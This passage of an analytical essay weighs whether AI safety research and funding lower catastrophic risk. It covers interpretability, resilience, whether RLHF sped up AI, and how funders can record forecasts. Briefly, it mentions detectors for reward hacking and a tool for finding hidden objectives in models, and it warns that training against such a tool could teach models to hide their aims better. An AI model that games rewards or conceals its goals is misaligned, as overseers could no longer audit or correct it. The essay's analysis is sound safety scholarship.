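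Someone replied with a rough count of how often researchers had cited each company's recent interpretability papers. Anthropic and DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI, which was far ahead of everyone else. These companies sell AI to similar customers, so if customers' dislike of black boxes were the main reason for the research, the differences should be smaller. Larger or more academic companies may publish more, but the count is still some evidence that concern about safety made a difference.

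Others pointed to better-staffed AI safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR and programmes that train new researchers. Another commenter objected that these are only intermediate steps, and that the sceptic doubted whether such steps reduce the danger.

The commercial argument has become stronger. Amodei says that companies can't use AI for some regulated decisions because nobody can explain its answers. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reported in September 2026 that it had found a clear internal signal of reward hacking and built detectors for it that take little compute. But Goodfire could draw on years of earlier research. One of the paper's senior contributors, Thomas McGrath, had helped start DeepMind's interpretability team. Commercial demand therefore explains much of the work in 2026, but not why a few people began it a decade earlier.

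Companies have the most reason to fund research that produces useful results within 18 months. Anthropic's change of direction may therefore be right for Anthropic and still give philanthropists and other outside funders a reason to favour research that takes longer.

### Resilience instead of prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt forecasts of extinction, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that safety work should aim to make society resilient, meaning better able to absorb failures and recover from them. Because a model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, they would put more of the defences where attacks arrive, such as in email filters. They also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few companies to prevent misuse would create single points of failure.

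Resilience measures are easier to audit than safeguards against an AI takeover. An email filter, for example, faces thousands of real attacks a day, so its owner can measure how often it fails, whereas a takeover safeguard may never have faced a real attempt. Resilience measures also have some value even if the catastrophe was never likely.

The main reply is that nobody recovers from extinction, so resilience is enough only if people would survive the worst failures. Some catastrophe-focused research already improves resilience, such as work on protecting power grids or detecting new pathogens early. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to divide a budget. Someone who thinks most of the expected harm comes from disasters with survivors should give resilience a large share, while someone who mainly fears extinction has to spend more on prevention.

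### Did alignment research speed up AI?

*Alignment* research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *What just happened?*, by a former OpenAI researcher, argues that this research did a great deal to make AI more powerful. Alignment researchers helped to develop *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. Some alignment researchers also worked on WebGPT, which could look things up online, because they thought this would make models more honest. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and its success brought many billions of dollars into the field.

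Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, replies that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations. *What just happened?* disputes this, citing an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that had not been through RLHF and gave some "fairly unhinged" answers.

Christiano also argues that holding back would only have delayed progress, which would then have come faster and more abruptly. The essay replies that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up almost every part of AI development, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. It leaves open whether the acceleration was bad for the world. Its main conclusion is that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals should not have great power.

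If companies would soon have developed RLHF for commercial reasons anyway, safety researchers deserve little blame for accelerating AI development, but also little credit for making chatbots better behaved. A critic can't consistently claim both that the research made no difference and that it started a race.

Even a short acceleration could add substantial risk. If the yearly hazard doubles every year, as in the earlier example, reaching each stage six months sooner raises the hazard at any given date by 41%. The research would have to remove 29% of that higher hazard to offset this increase. If the hazard grows by half each year, the required reduction is 18%. Nobody has a good estimate of how many months RLHF saved, so these figures only illustrate how much the acceleration could matter.

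The same ambiguity applies to safety-minded companies. Anthropic says that several members of its founding team found in 2019 that AI improves predictably with more computing power, which encouraged companies to build larger models. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) accuses the company of racing towards the most capable AI it thinks it can control, but accepts that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

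### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety work could make things worse even if it never speeds up AI. They compare it to giving chalk to a rock climber who is four feet up and certain to fall. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't save her. It is better to refuse her the chalk, because a fall now would only break a few bones and a fall from higher up would be worse.

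They apply the same reasoning to AI. If a serious failure is certain, and will be worse if AI is more powerful when it happens, then safety work that postpones the failure until AI is more powerful increases the expected harm. By "failure" they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they say other definitions would also work.

The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose a failure today would do one unit of damage and a failure postponed by safety work would do ten. If failure is certain, the safety work makes the harm ten times as large. But if the work has a better than 90% chance of preventing the failure, it lowers the expected harm.

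Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can ever be so reliable, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and because safety requires precision that causing damage does not. Even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, they argue, the danger will still sometimes exceed the protection, and each lapse will be worse as AI becomes more powerful. These are good reasons not to expect perfection, but they don't show that failure is certain. The damage also can't keep growing forever if extinction is the worst outcome, although Cappelen and colleagues suggest that some outcomes could be worse.

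Another reply is that people learn from failures. The accident at Three Mile Island led regulators to study near misses, and the estimated risk of a meltdown then fell sharply. This partly supports Cappelen and colleagues, because it suggests a small early failure can be useful. But AI companies can learn from break-ins during tests, as they did in 2026, without waiting for a disaster that kills 10,000 people. Cappelen and colleagues answer that institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI.

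They also accept that some safety measures help AI become more powerful while reducing the harm if it fails. The argument is strongest against research that makes a risky system easier to sell without making it much safer in the long run, as critics say RLHF does. It is much weaker against audits, which can show how powerful a system is and warn that it is about to fail.

### What a funder should write down

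Many of these disputes are hard to settle because nobody recorded their expectations at the time. Suppose a foundation is about to give $2 million for a tool that finds hidden objectives in AI models. Its record might read as follows, with invented numbers:

- **Danger:** a 3% chance by 2040 of a catastrophe caused by a model with hidden aims.
- **Result:** a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 auditors using the tool will find at least 60% of the objectives planted by an outside group.
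- **Adoption:** a 25% chance that at least two leading developers will use it before releasing models by the end of 2029.
- **Without the grant:** a company would probably build something similar two years later.
- **Possible harm:** a 10% chance that developers will train models against the tool and so teach them to hide their aims better.
- **Reason to stop:** auditors still find fewer than 20% of planted objectives in mid-2028.

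Some organisations already do part of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals the company has since completed or changed. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to do the same. It gave a deadline of January 2027, described how it would make the comparison and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. In October it reported that it had reached the goal. The main weaknesses are that Anthropic judged the result itself and that "moderate confidence" could mean 40% or 70%.

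Open Philanthropy recorded some of the beliefs behind its spending. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a team there that investigated whether AI would come soon, develop fast, have large effects and be dangerous. Looking back, Carlsmith considers the choice of questions prescient. A reviewer can already check much of what the team wrote about timing, but little of what it wrote about danger. The reviewer should also come from outside the team.

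Predictions about individual projects are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, because a funder can make many of them and see the results within a few years. Suppose a foundation estimates that each of 50 independent projects has a 30% chance of meeting its goal. If the estimate is right, about 15 should succeed, and the number would usually fall between 9 and 21. If only five succeed, the foundation was probably too optimistic.

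A funder should also keep a list of the applications it nearly accepted. If most of those projects found money elsewhere and produced similar results, the funder's grants probably made less difference than it thought. If most never happened, the work it funded probably wouldn't have happened without it either.
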